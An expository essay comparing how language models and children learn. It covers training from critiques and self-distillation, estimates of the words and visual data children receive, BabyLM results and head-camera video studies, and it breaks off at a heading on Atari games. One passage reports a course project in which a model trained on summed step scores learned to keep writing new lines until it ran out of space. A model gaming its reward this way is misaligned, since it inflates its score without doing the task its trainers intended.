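Developers teach a language model mostly through what Turing called unemotional channels. In pretraining, the model predicts trillions of tokens of text, without reward or punishment. Developers then train it to imitate demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. They also write principles for how the model should behave. They can put these principles in the model's input, or train the model to answer the same way without them. Researchers call this training self-distillation, because the model with the principles in its input teaches the same model without them. Users add their own instructions, which the model can follow without any change to its parameters. After the model attempts a task, a person, another model or a computer can give it text feedback, such as a critique of an essay or an error message like "division by zero".

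The channels Turing described carried orders from a teacher to a pupil, so users' instructions match them best. Pretraining text is a weaker match because most of the people who wrote it were not addressing a machine.

### How close is this to Turing's plan?

Turing wanted to use rewards to train a machine to obey orders in a language, then teach it mainly through such orders. Developers do something similar. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it gets, so it may follow a question with more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Demonstrations and rewards train it to treat the question as a request. A user can then get a translation with a one-sentence request, and the model needs no further rewards to produce it.

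Turing left open how many rewards a machine would need to learn the language itself. Language models need no rewards for this because they learn language in pretraining. Rewards then only have to make some ways of responding more likely than others, which takes far fewer bits of information than learning a language does. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) takes Turing's passage to mean that machine learning should reach higher levels of abstraction through language, as children do. Language models have done so, but mostly by predicting text, which Turing did not propose.

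Turing's example was also a symbolic language, and one version of his machine had logical inference built in. Freer and colleagues point out that contemporaries such as John McCarthy also hoped to get common-sense reasoning from a logical language. Language models have no built-in logic and no store of propositions marked as proved or conjectured. They learn ordinary languages from examples, along with whatever reasoning they can do. Turing's machine would have carried out orders automatically, but an order to a language model only changes the probabilities of the tokens it writes next, usually in favour of obeying.

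A teacher could also have looked in the logical machine's store to see what it had accepted as true, but nobody can simply read what a neural network has accepted from its billions of parameters. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and that learned processes never give completely certain results. *Formal Raising* (2026), a paper on building ethical properties into AI, describes his remark about the teacher's ignorance as anticipating a central difficulty of modern neural networks.

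As late as 2015, three Facebook researchers planned an education much closer to Turing's. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) describes a learner that starts with no knowledge and can only receive and send bits. A simple scripted teacher sends it messages and rewards of +1 or −1, and the learner has to work out how to ask questions and move around a small simulated world. It would talk to people and search the internet only after this "kindergarten". Language models took these steps in the opposite order, training first on much of the internet and later with rewards.

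### Learning from a critique

A model that reads a good critique of its attempt can often correct that attempt. It is harder to make the model's first attempt at a new problem better.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each episode, the model attempted a task, read a critique by a much larger model, and revised its attempt. The researchers then tested only first attempts, with no critique, because users want a good answer straight away.

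The obvious method is to reward both attempts. On most tasks this made first attempts hardly any better than ordinary reward training with a single attempt and no critique. Song and colleagues' own two methods did much better:

| Task | Before training | Rewards, one attempt | Rewards, two attempts | Training on revisions | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who lies and who tells the truth | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
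| Finding the shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Puzzle with a grid of zeros and ones | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, a set of competition problems | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

A second attempt adds so little because the model writes its first attempt before the critique exists. Rewarding good revisions teaches the model to use a critique, but the test includes none. The grid puzzle is an exception where the plain method does not fail.

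Training on revisions carries the lesson over to first attempts. The training program takes the revised attempt, removes the critique from the input, and treats the revision as if the model had written it in reply to the question alone. It then makes the revision's tokens more or less likely according to

adjustment = reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

Suppose one of four first attempts succeeds and, after critiques, all four revisions do. Each revision scores 1, and subtracting the first attempts' average of 0.25 gives it an adjustment of +0.75. Ordinary reward training would compare the revisions with one another instead, so all four adjustments would be zero and the model would learn nothing when the critiques worked best.

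This calculation has a known bias, because the model wrote the revisions after seeing the critique. To correct it, the program should in theory multiply each adjustment by the revision's probability without the critique, divided by its probability with it. But if every token is 1% less likely without the critique, this ratio falls to about 0.00004 over 1,000 tokens. A few unusual revisions would then dominate the training. Song and colleagues found that leaving the ratio out worked better than including it, even when they limited its size.

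In the other method, the model also learns to write the critique itself, given the question and its own attempt. The program maximises

reward − λ × surprise at the critique

where λ sets how much the critique counts. This helps most when the model nearly always fails, because every failed attempt still comes with a critique, and every token of the critique gives the model an error to learn from. The trained model can also criticise its own work during a test. When it did so for up to five rounds, its answers improved, though the gains levelled off after a few.

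Song and colleagues also tested whether the content of the critiques mattered, by replacing each one with a single sentence stating that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Training on revisions then worked clearly worse. This is good evidence for Turing's point that words can teach things a learner can't get from being told only whether an answer is right or wrong.

The gains were largest on puzzles where the test problems closely resembled the training problems. On MATH500 the two methods beat ordinary reward training by only 2 to 8 points, depending on the method and the training problems. The critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the pupil, so some of the improvement may come from the critic's greater knowledge. Training the pupil to imitate the critic's own solutions would have shown how much, but the main comparison did not include such a method.

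### Rereading an attempt after the feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without both the larger model and the revised attempt. In their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the model makes an attempt and receives feedback. The program then puts the feedback into the input and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of the original attempt:

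adjustment for a token = log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

In one example, the model is asked for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes a range that ends at n + 1, which in Python includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its input, the model gives a much lower probability to the part of the code that sets the end of the range, and nearly the same probabilities as before to the rest. If a token's probability falls from 90% to 10%, its adjustment is the natural log of 1/9, or about −2.2. A token whose probability stays the same gets an adjustment of zero. Training therefore changes the faulty part and leaves the rest alone, whereas simply marking the answer wrong would count against all of it. The program makes the same calculation for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so training also makes better alternatives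 more likely.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, using 131 programming contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. The feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and, when available, one of the model's own successful attempts at the same problem. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%. An improved version of ordinary reward training reached 41.2%, which SDPO matched with a quarter as many attempts. In a shorter comparison, SDPO reached 39.9% with only error messages and failed tests, 42.6% with only successful attempts, and 48.3% with both.

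The widely quoted threefold reduction in attempts comes from another experiment, in which the model kept training on a single problem until it solved it. Ordinary reward training cannot start on such a problem until the first success, whereas SDPO can use the error messages from failed attempts. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine problems so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of including a success. To reach a 22% chance of solving a problem, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeatedly sampling from the unchanged model or keeping the feedback from earlier attempts in the model's input. After 2,750 attempts, SDPO had solved 53.2% of the problems on average, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for keeping the feedback. The feedback was not simply giving away the answer, since reading it once was rarely enough to solve these problems. But the experiment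 used only nine problems, and the reduction was smaller, about 2.4-fold, on 19 somewhat easier ones.

SDPO also needs a model that can use feedback well. Its advantage was slight with the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than ordinary reward training with an older model of 1.5 billion parameters.

### A stronger teacher that marks every token

If a stronger model is available, it can mark the pupil's attempt instead. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a blog post from October 2025, explains the method with chess. Learning from rewards is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. Imitating a teacher's solutions is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions in which a beginner gets into trouble. In on-policy distillation, the pupil plays its own games and the teacher grades every move. The score for each token is

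log(teacher's probability / pupil's probability)

which is SDPO's formula with a different teacher.

The post reports that, in one experiment, this needed 50 to 100 times less computation than reward training. Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters by reward on mathematics problems for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for the original model, which caught up in fewer than 10 steps, or 7 to 10 times fewer. The rest of the saving came from shorter attempts and smaller batches, which are enough because scores for every token are less noisy than one score per attempt.

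The teacher in this experiment had itself learned by reward, so training both models took more computation than reward training alone. The experiment shows how little computation is needed to pass on a strategy that a model has already found, but it provides little evidence about how much is needed to find one. Distillation makes more sense when a stronger teacher already exists. Qwen3's developers raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME to 67.6% with 17,920 hours of reward training on graphics chips, and to 74.4% when they used 1,800 hours of distillation instead.

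Distillation can also reduce the number of problems a pupil needs. In another experiment, the pupil roughly matched its teacher after training on a single mathematics problem, though it attempted that problem 5,120 times.

### Scoring each step

A teacher can score each step of the reasoning, which is more detailed than a verdict on the whole attempt but less detailed than a score for every token. The scorer is usually a separate model that estimates whether a step leads toward a correct answer. According to Hübotter and colleagues, such models typically learn from numerical rewards themselves, so their scores largely reflect the verdicts on many earlier attempts.

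In a 2026 Stanford course project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis compared all three kinds of score on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Before training, the model solved about 37.5% of a set of math problems. It reached about 52% with one verdict per attempt, but only 43% with a teacher's score for every token. With step scores, it reached 48% and then fell to zero. The scoring model did not check the final answer, every new line counted as a step, and the program added up the scores, so the model learned to write more and more lines until it ran out of space before giving an answer, much as some programs walked the cartoon dog back and forth to collect treats.

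More frequent scores therefore don't guarantee better learning. But the result may underestimate how much the stronger teacher can help, because its own solutions averaged about 3,200 tokens and the pupil had to stop at 1,536.

### How much information does each kind of feedback carry?

A rough comparison is possible for an attempt of 1,000 tokens in 20 steps. It treats every score as a plain good or bad, and uses Ord's estimate of about 3 bits per token for written text:

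| What the teacher sends | Rough amount of information |
|---|---|
| A verdict on the whole attempt | up to 1 bit |
| A score for each step | up to 20 bits |
| A critique of 50 tokens | about 150 bits |
| A score for each token | up to 1,000 bits |
| A worked solution of 1,000 tokens | about 3,000 bits |

Graded scores would carry more than this, and much of the information in a critique or a solution is only about its wording.

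SDPO belongs with the critique, although it adjusts every token, because the model calculates those adjustments from the feedback and what it already knows. They add no information beyond the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on science questions and on choosing software tools, using the model's own successful attempts as the only feedback, so the verdicts on those attempts were the only new information from outside. SDPO still averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary reward training, so it must have made better use of the same information.

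### Who can write the feedback?

All the richer methods depend on correct feedback. A computer can produce error messages automatically, but critiquing an essay or a research plan requires understanding the work. Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may learn nothing from misleading feedback, and Song and colleagues expect that developers would have to filter real users' comments.

Song and colleagues point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use as a teacher. They can still use a critic, since it is often easier to find a mistake than to avoid it. A teacher also only needs to be better at the skill being taught. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on company documents, the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the earlier version of the same model as the teacher, which brought the score back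 to 83% without losing the new knowledge.

### When the feedback gives away the answer

The most informative feedback is a complete solution, but a model that learns from a copy of itself that can see the solution can pick up bad habits. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a model 100 mathematics problems that it usually failed. Without the solutions, it solved 30% of them, using about 13,000 tokens per answer and words such as "wait" and "perhaps" about 180 times. With a full solution in its input, it solved 98%, using under 1,900 tokens and such words about nine times.

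Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers that it had written either alone or with the solution in view. Its AIME score fell slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, after training on the answers written alone, but dropped to 20.2% after training on the others. The model had learned to write as if it already knew the answer, so it no longer stopped to check its work. SDPO with full solutions also lowered the AIME score, by about 40%, though the same method worked well in chemistry. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to the chemistry problems being less varied, which meant that a short, confident style did no harm.

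Leaked answers can also make a method look better than it is. Some methods have a model rewrite a question to make it easier for the pupil, and the rewritten question may contain the answer. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that this can inflate apparent gains by 10 to 20%.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, re-examined a method in which one copy of a model, the teacher, sees the reference solution and marks the attempts of another copy, the pupil. The teacher was also set to reason at length before answering, while the pupil answered directly. On three mathematics contests, the pupil's average score rose from 19.3% to 33.1%. It rose just as much when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when the teacher saw no solution. When the teacher did not reason at length, the score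 stayed at about 20% whatever the teacher saw. The pupil had learned the teacher's habit of long reasoning and, as far as these scores show, nothing from the solutions.

### Do the gains carry over to new problems?

Adhinarta and colleagues also found a weakness in the programming results for SDPO. Hübotter and colleagues hid half of the tests for each problem during training, but they trained and evaluated the model on the same problems. Adhinarta and colleagues trained three models and kept half of the problems out of training. After 200 steps, ordinary reward training improved accuracy on these new problems by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered it by 0.5 to 9.9 points. On the problems used in training, SDPO was ahead at first, as originally reported, but ordinary reward training later overtook it in two of the three models.

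Averaged over four sciences and tool use, SDPO and ordinary reward training did about equally well on the subject used for training. But training on any one of the sciences with SDPO lowered the average score on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while ordinary reward training raised it slightly. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, likewise found that self-distillation improved performance in mathematics and programming only under narrow conditions, in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

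These findings undermine the claim that SDPO is a more efficient way to learn programming in general. They count much less against the threefold saving on single hard problems, because the aim there was to solve that one problem. Adhinarta and colleagues did not test Song and colleagues' methods, so the findings do not directly apply to them. Song and colleagues keep the reward in the calculation, so training makes a revision less likely if it turns out wrong, whereas basic SDPO trains the model to match whatever it predicts after reading the feedback, whether or not that leads to a right answer.

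### Correcting a mistake or continuing it

A stronger teacher model can still mislead a pupil model when it marks the pupil's own attempts, because it scores each token given everything the pupil has written so far. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the pupil is asked how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan and treats the question as pure arithmetic, ignoring that ice melts. The teacher penalises the phrases that lead to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the earlier text.

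Yang and colleagues tested what happens when such mistakes dominate the training. They used larger models to help train a small model on problems it solved at most 75% of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight versions, even though the pupil's predictions came closer to the teacher's. The size of the drop is uncertain because many tests had only 30 problems, and one version lost anywhere from 0 to 20 points when repeated. As a check, they used the same training program with a weaker pupil and an easier set of problems, and accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.2%.

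Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, also found that the teacher's scores become unreliable when a long attempt drifts from what the teacher would write. Their changes to the method improved its performance by 19.8%. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the teacher and the pupil must reason in compatible ways and the teacher must be able to do something the pupil's earlier training did not cover, so a higher score alone does not make a model a good teacher.

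Repairing a model's own reasoning may work better than showing it a reference solution. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) argues that a reference solution often fails to address the model's particular mistake, so the model learns the right conclusion but keeps its faulty reasoning. The paper's method finds where an attempt went wrong, corrects that part and builds on the valid steps before it. The paper reports substantial gains across several problem sets and model sizes. Parents do something similar when they rephrase a child's faulty sentence.

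## How much data does a child get, and what can a network learn from as much?

Between 2006 and 2009, 329 families near Denver took part in a study of the talk that small children hear. Once a month, the child carried a running sound recorder in a pocket all day, and software estimated how many words adults spoke nearby, to the child or to anyone else. After the first few months of life, the average was about 12,600 words in a 12-hour day, and it stayed near that level up to age four, the oldest age analyzed. At that rate, a child would hear 4.6 million words a year and 60 million by age 13.

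This count leaves out television, other children and everything the child reads. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on no more words than a child gets, uses a round figure of 100 million words by age 13. Among the 84 two-year-olds in *Growing Up in a Digital World*, the number of adult words heard in a day ranged from 4,228 to 34,418. If every day were like the recorded one, the totals by age 13 would range from 20 million to 163 million.

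For adults, *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or read. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words in 18 years. The hourly rate is towards the upper end of the averages researchers have recorded in English-speaking homes, which range from 972 to 2,729. Keen readers could still exceed it. Reading for an hour a day at 240 words a minute adds over 5 million words a year, more than the Denver children heard.

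### Trillions of tokens against millions of words

The companies with the strongest models don't publish the size of their training sets, but some developers do, and an essay on the forum LessWrong collects their figures. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 were trained on about 15 trillion tokens each, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. The table treats a word as one token, but a word is usually slightly more than one, so the ratios are slightly overstated.

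| Training text | Ratio to 100 million words (age 13) | Ratio to 200 million words (adult) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 15 trillion | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| 40 trillion | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 100 trillion | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

The claim that models need between 50,000 and 500,000 times as much text as a person is easier to defend than the figure of a million that people often give. A million times as much text as an adult gets would be 200 trillion tokens, five times the largest set in the essay's list.

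None of these ratios measures sample efficiency, because the learners don't end up at the same level. Models can write code in twenty programming languages and summarise a paper on kidney disease in Portuguese, which no 13-year-old can do. The ratios also depend on how much text developers choose to use. In 2023, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the first report on the contest, put the gap between models and children at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The factor has grown since then because training sets grew. That growth isn't evidence that models have become worse at learning from a given page.

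### Counting what the eyes send

Children also see, hear, touch and move, so words are only a small part of their data. In 2024 the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated the size of the visual part. He assumed that each of the two million nerve fibres running from the eyes to the brain carries 10 bytes a second, and multiplied by the 16,000 hours a child is awake in its first four years. The total is 57 times the size of a text of 10 trillion tokens stored at two bytes each. By the age of 12, the total would be about 170 times the size of that text.

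The essay that Byrnes answered corrects this estimate, partly using a source he had pointed out. In 2006 Koch and others measured the signals that cells in a guinea pig's retina send in response to natural scenes, and from these estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, which is 10 bits per fibre instead of 10 bytes. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the essay counts the second as adding only a fifth more. For the text, it uses a larger training set but counts only 4 bits per token, roughly the information left after allowing for how predictable English is.

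| Up to the age of 12 | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres per eye | 1 million | 1 million |
| Bits per second per fibre | 80 | 10 |
| Allowance for the second eye | × 2 | × 1.2 |
| Waking time | 173 million seconds | 200 million seconds |
| Visual input | about 3,450 terabytes | about 300 terabytes |
| Text for comparison | 20 terabytes (10 trillion tokens at 16 bits) | 20 terabytes (40 trillion tokens at 4 bits) |
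| Ratio | about 170 | about 15 |

The essay's guess is that the other senses might double the total. By this count, a 12-year-old has taken in far more information than the largest disclosed text collection contains.

But a learner may not be able to use much of that information, because so much of it is repeated. A child who spends an afternoon in one room sees the same wallpaper thousands of times. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that the senses deliver only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A hundred billion is about 260 tokens per waking second, while the corrected retinal estimate, converted at 4 bits a token, comes to 3 million per second. Little evidence supports either conversion, and whether the child or the model has more data depends on which one is used. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts what children see should also count the images used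 to train models.

### What people born blind or deaf can tell us

Both Byrnes and *The data black hole at the center of AI* point to people who lack one of these streams. Byrnes estimates from memory that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. People born blind receive none of it, and he observes that they are as intelligent and competent as anyone else except at tasks that directly require sight. He says the same of deafblind people.

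Blind children learn to talk in ordinary homes, which is good evidence against the idea that people need fewer words than networks because they see so much. If that idea were right, blind children should need far more words than sighted children before they could talk. However, neither author cites research on how quickly blind children learn to talk.

The argument is much weaker against the broader idea that experience of the world matters. Even if only 1% of the data is not visual, 1% of the corrected estimate is 24 trillion bits by the age of 12, as much information as 6 trillion tokens of text. A blind child learns by touch and hearing that cups hold water and break when dropped. So a person can do without most of the bits, but nobody has shown that a person could do without all contact with objects; even Helen Keller, Turing's example, had her sense of touch.

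The case of deaf people is harder to use as evidence. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says that those who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent, but it gives no count of those words, and a deaf child whose parents sign sees language all day. Deaf children who get neither speech nor signs in their early years often have lasting trouble with grammar, which suggests that language is much harder to replace than sight.

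### Training a model on 100 million words

Another way to compare the learners is to train a network on only as many words as a child gets. The BabyLM challenge has done this since 2023, with a main track that allows 100 million words and a smaller one that allows 10 million. Entrants may choose their own text or use the organisers' collection. The 100-million-word version of that collection contains 29 million words of conversation with young children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia and 9 million from adult conversation (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

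The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, as in "The toys in the box are broken" and "The toys in the box is broken". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In other tests, the model must judge which of two situations is plausible, work out what is in a box after several things have gone in and out, or form the past tense of an invented verb. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) explains that organisers of the 2026 round also check whether a model has difficulty with the same words as human readers, and whether it learns words in the same order as children.

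Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared the grammar scores across several rounds and related studies:

| Learner | Words in training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, an ordinary next-word model | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million | 81% |
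| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| One adult | | about 90% |
| Twenty adults' answers combined | | 96% |

GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks in the same text. Ten times as much text raised its score by only 5 points, so it had learned most of what this test measures from the first 10 million words. Larger training sets may not add much either. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models in the 100-million-word track scored about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on trillions of words. For learning basic grammar, then, nearly all of the extra text behind the ratio in the first table is unnecessary.

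The word limit is less strict than it sounds. The first two rounds set no limit on how many times a model could train on its text. Since 2025 the limit has been ten passes, so a model in the main track may still process a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers argued that people can return to what they remember hearing, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this. The text can also come from a model trained on more data than the limit allows. A third of GPT-BERT's winning mixture in 2024 came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that a much larger language model wrote. That model learned to write so clearly by training on far more than 100 million words.

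Progress slowed after the limit was tightened. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the new rules as a baseline. In the main track it averaged up to 63.0 on the language tests, while the best new entry, a diffusion model, reached 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, a new entry beat the baseline, 58.3 to 57.3. More of that model's training was on the words it predicted least accurately.

The 2025 round also had a track for learning from a teacher. In the winning entry, a small model wrote continuations of stories, a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity, and the small model trained on the scores by reinforcement learning. It averaged 54.4, slightly below the 55.4 of a GPT-2 model trained only on the organisers' text. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that teaching of this kind does not yet work as well as training on text alone.

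*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from a combined 100 million tokens. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best BLiMP score in any of the three languages in early May was 80.75%, on the English test in the main track. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe the model that led the multilingual track when they submitted it. They used a large language model to summarise the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. This, together with a bigger network that reads single characters, raised the score by 11 points over their starting model. Training on text from a large language model is a good way to win under the rules, but, as with Cosmopedia, it makes the count of 100 million words hard to interpret.

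### Does it help to start with easy sentences?

Parents speak to babies in short, simple sentences, and their speech gets more complex as children grow. Many entrants have tried to copy this by ordering the training text from easy to hard. They have ranked sentences by length, variety of vocabulary and how deeply phrases are nested. This was the most popular approach in the 2025 round, as it had been before, but the results have been disappointing. Bazin and colleagues report no consistent improvement from any hand-chosen ordering.

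Ordering the training text according to the model's progress works better. Some entrants measured how strongly each piece of text affected the model's predictions early in training, then ordered the text by that measure. This changed the results substantially, but it's hard to see how a parent could do anything similar.

Speech addressed to children doesn't seem to be especially good training text either. Bazin and colleagues cite GPT-2 models that got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of such speech or on the same amount of Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which collects child-sized training texts in many languages, cites a study with mixed results in English, French and German. But in another comparison, a collection made up mostly of speech did better than Wikipedia.

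Bazin and colleagues infer that models and children learn differently, since a good model of a child should benefit from the conditions a child learns in. This inference is weaker than it looks, because simple speech may matter less to children than English-speaking parents suppose. Bazin and colleagues mention the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. Simple speech may also help children with tasks a text-only model doesn't have to do, such as finding where one word stops and the next begins.

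### Learning from one child's video

A transcript doesn't show the things people are talking about, so researchers use video from cameras that children wear on their heads. The best-known collection, SAYCam, follows three children, called S, A and Y, from 6 to 32 months of age, for an hour or two a week. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) gives the total as about 500 hours, including 221 from S.

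*Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) used only the pictures. On average, its networks performed 65 to 70% as well as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and about as well as one trained on a tenth of ImageNet. A network with random parameters reached 19%. Adding video from the other two children to the video from S raised the figure only from 69.7% to 70.2%. The networks also responded more to backgrounds than to objects, perhaps because the same rooms appear so often.

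In 2024 Vong and others trained networks on the words as well as the video. Vong and Lake (2025) explain the method in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*. One network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the words someone said at that moment. Training makes the two lists more similar to each other and less similar to the lists for frames and words from other moments. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the list for "ball" becomes similar to the lists for pictures of balls.

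The model learned from 61 hours of S's recordings, less than 1% of the time S was awake over those two years. In the test, it had to pick which of four frames matched a word. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 common categories, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, a model that learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, scored only 66.7% on the same test.

That comparison makes the small model look better than it is. The test frames came from S's home, as did the model's training frames, and some categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous in almost any picture. On 64 categories shown in other pictures, the model's results were modest. The model also received speech as separate written words, whereas a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound. The test covers only names for visible things, not verbs like "want" or grammar.

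Vong and Lake then repeated the experiment with all three children, using speech recognition software to write the transcripts. On 41 categories, the best models for S, Y and A were right 51%, 49% and 43% of the time. A's result was probably lower because A's parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see. Training on about 3.5 times as much of S's video raised accuracy on the original test only from 57% to 63%. Networks that made more use of the other words in a sentence did no better, though a test on single words is unlikely to show an advantage.

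A later model, *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), depended heavily on familiar surroundings. It scored 55.2% on tests built from the children's videos and 41.1% on the same kinds of test built from videos adults recorded. Guessing would give 31.8%, so the model lost over half of its advantage over guessing when the point of view changed, whereas infants cope with such changes far better.

Researchers disagree about how much a network could learn about the physical world this way. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that a child's visual data may not be enough. It tested networks with pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and counted how often the impossible one produced the larger prediction error. Psychologists use a similar method with babies, who look longer at events that seem impossible. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*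 (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its models learn to predict how a scene will change over a fraction of a second, using either 868 hours of video from 34 children or 132 hours from one of them. Both papers leave out what a baby learns by pushing things over.

### What a child-sized text teaches and what it doesn't

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on speech recorded in 20 English-speaking homes, both separately and together. On a grammar test that uses only simple words, GPT-2 models trained on one home's recordings averaged 55%, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on all 20 homes scored 67%. Its training data came to 2.8 million tokens, which is no more speech than a Denver child hears in about seven months.

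The same models learned almost nothing about the world. On a test of everyday social and physical knowledge, they scored 50%, which is chance, however much of the speech they trained on. They also scored at chance when they had to infer that an invented kind of animal shares the properties of animals in general. Transcripts may not contain facts such as that water runs downhill, because people rarely tell a two-year-old what the child can see. Models did better on meaning when they trained on child-like dialogues written by GPT-4, although GPT-4 itself had trained on far more language than a child gets.

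*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) found that models specialize in the home that supplied their text, largely because each family has its own vocabulary. With the amount of text fixed at 100,000 words, drawing it from more children made the models better at predicting new speech from a mixture of homes but had no clear effect on their grammar.

Networks trained on 100 million words also fail to learn some rules of grammar. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner whose rule was to move the first "is" would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children hear few sentences that show which rule is right, and the linguist Noam Chomsky concluded from cases like this that part of grammar must be innate. According to Bazin and colleagues,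 small models hardly beat guessing on such questions, and increasing their training data from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. By age five, children have heard about 50 million words, by their estimate, and handle syntax much as adults do.

Bazin and colleagues say these failures do not support Chomsky. Experiments with networks that have no built-in grammar have not shown that a learner can manage without one on a child's data, but the failure of a few designs does not prove that it is impossible. Wilcox et al. (2025) are more hopeful about the first BabyLM round, in which models learned robust generalisations about language from 100 million words, though not by methods that resemble a child's. The two judgements are compatible if we distinguish common constructions from rare ones. Agreement like that between "toys" and "are" is very common and can be learned from the amount of text a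 child gets. For a rule that depends on rare sentences, a child must be getting help from somewhere else.

Models learn other abilities late or not at all. In the 2025 round, they began to improve on the past tense of invented verbs only after the first 10 to 50 million words. Entrants' scores for everyday knowledge stayed only a few points above 50%. Charpentier and colleagues also mention a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer.

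The organisers wanted to reduce the computation the contest requires by replacing some tests, for which each model needs extra training, with instructions in the model's input. This relies on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples without any change to the parameters. The small models couldn't do it reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for this ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which would be at least five hundred years of listening at the Denver rate.

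## How much practice do people and machines need to learn a game or a skill?

People and machines are easier to compare on games than on language, because a computer can record every action of both and score them in the same way. Most studies use games for the Atari console of the late 1970s. DQN, a program from 2015, trained on about 39 days of play for each game. Researchers compared its scores with those of a professional games tester who had practised each game for two hours, so the machine had over 450 times as much practice.

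Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a common scale:

normalised score = (program's score − random player's score) / (tester's score − random player's score)

A program that presses buttons at random gets 0, and one that equals the tester gets 1.

Researchers then tried to match both the tester's score and practice time. The usual test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or a little under two hours of play per game, a five-hundredth of what DQN had. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to beat the tester within this limit on both mean and median score.

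### Replaying, imagining and planning

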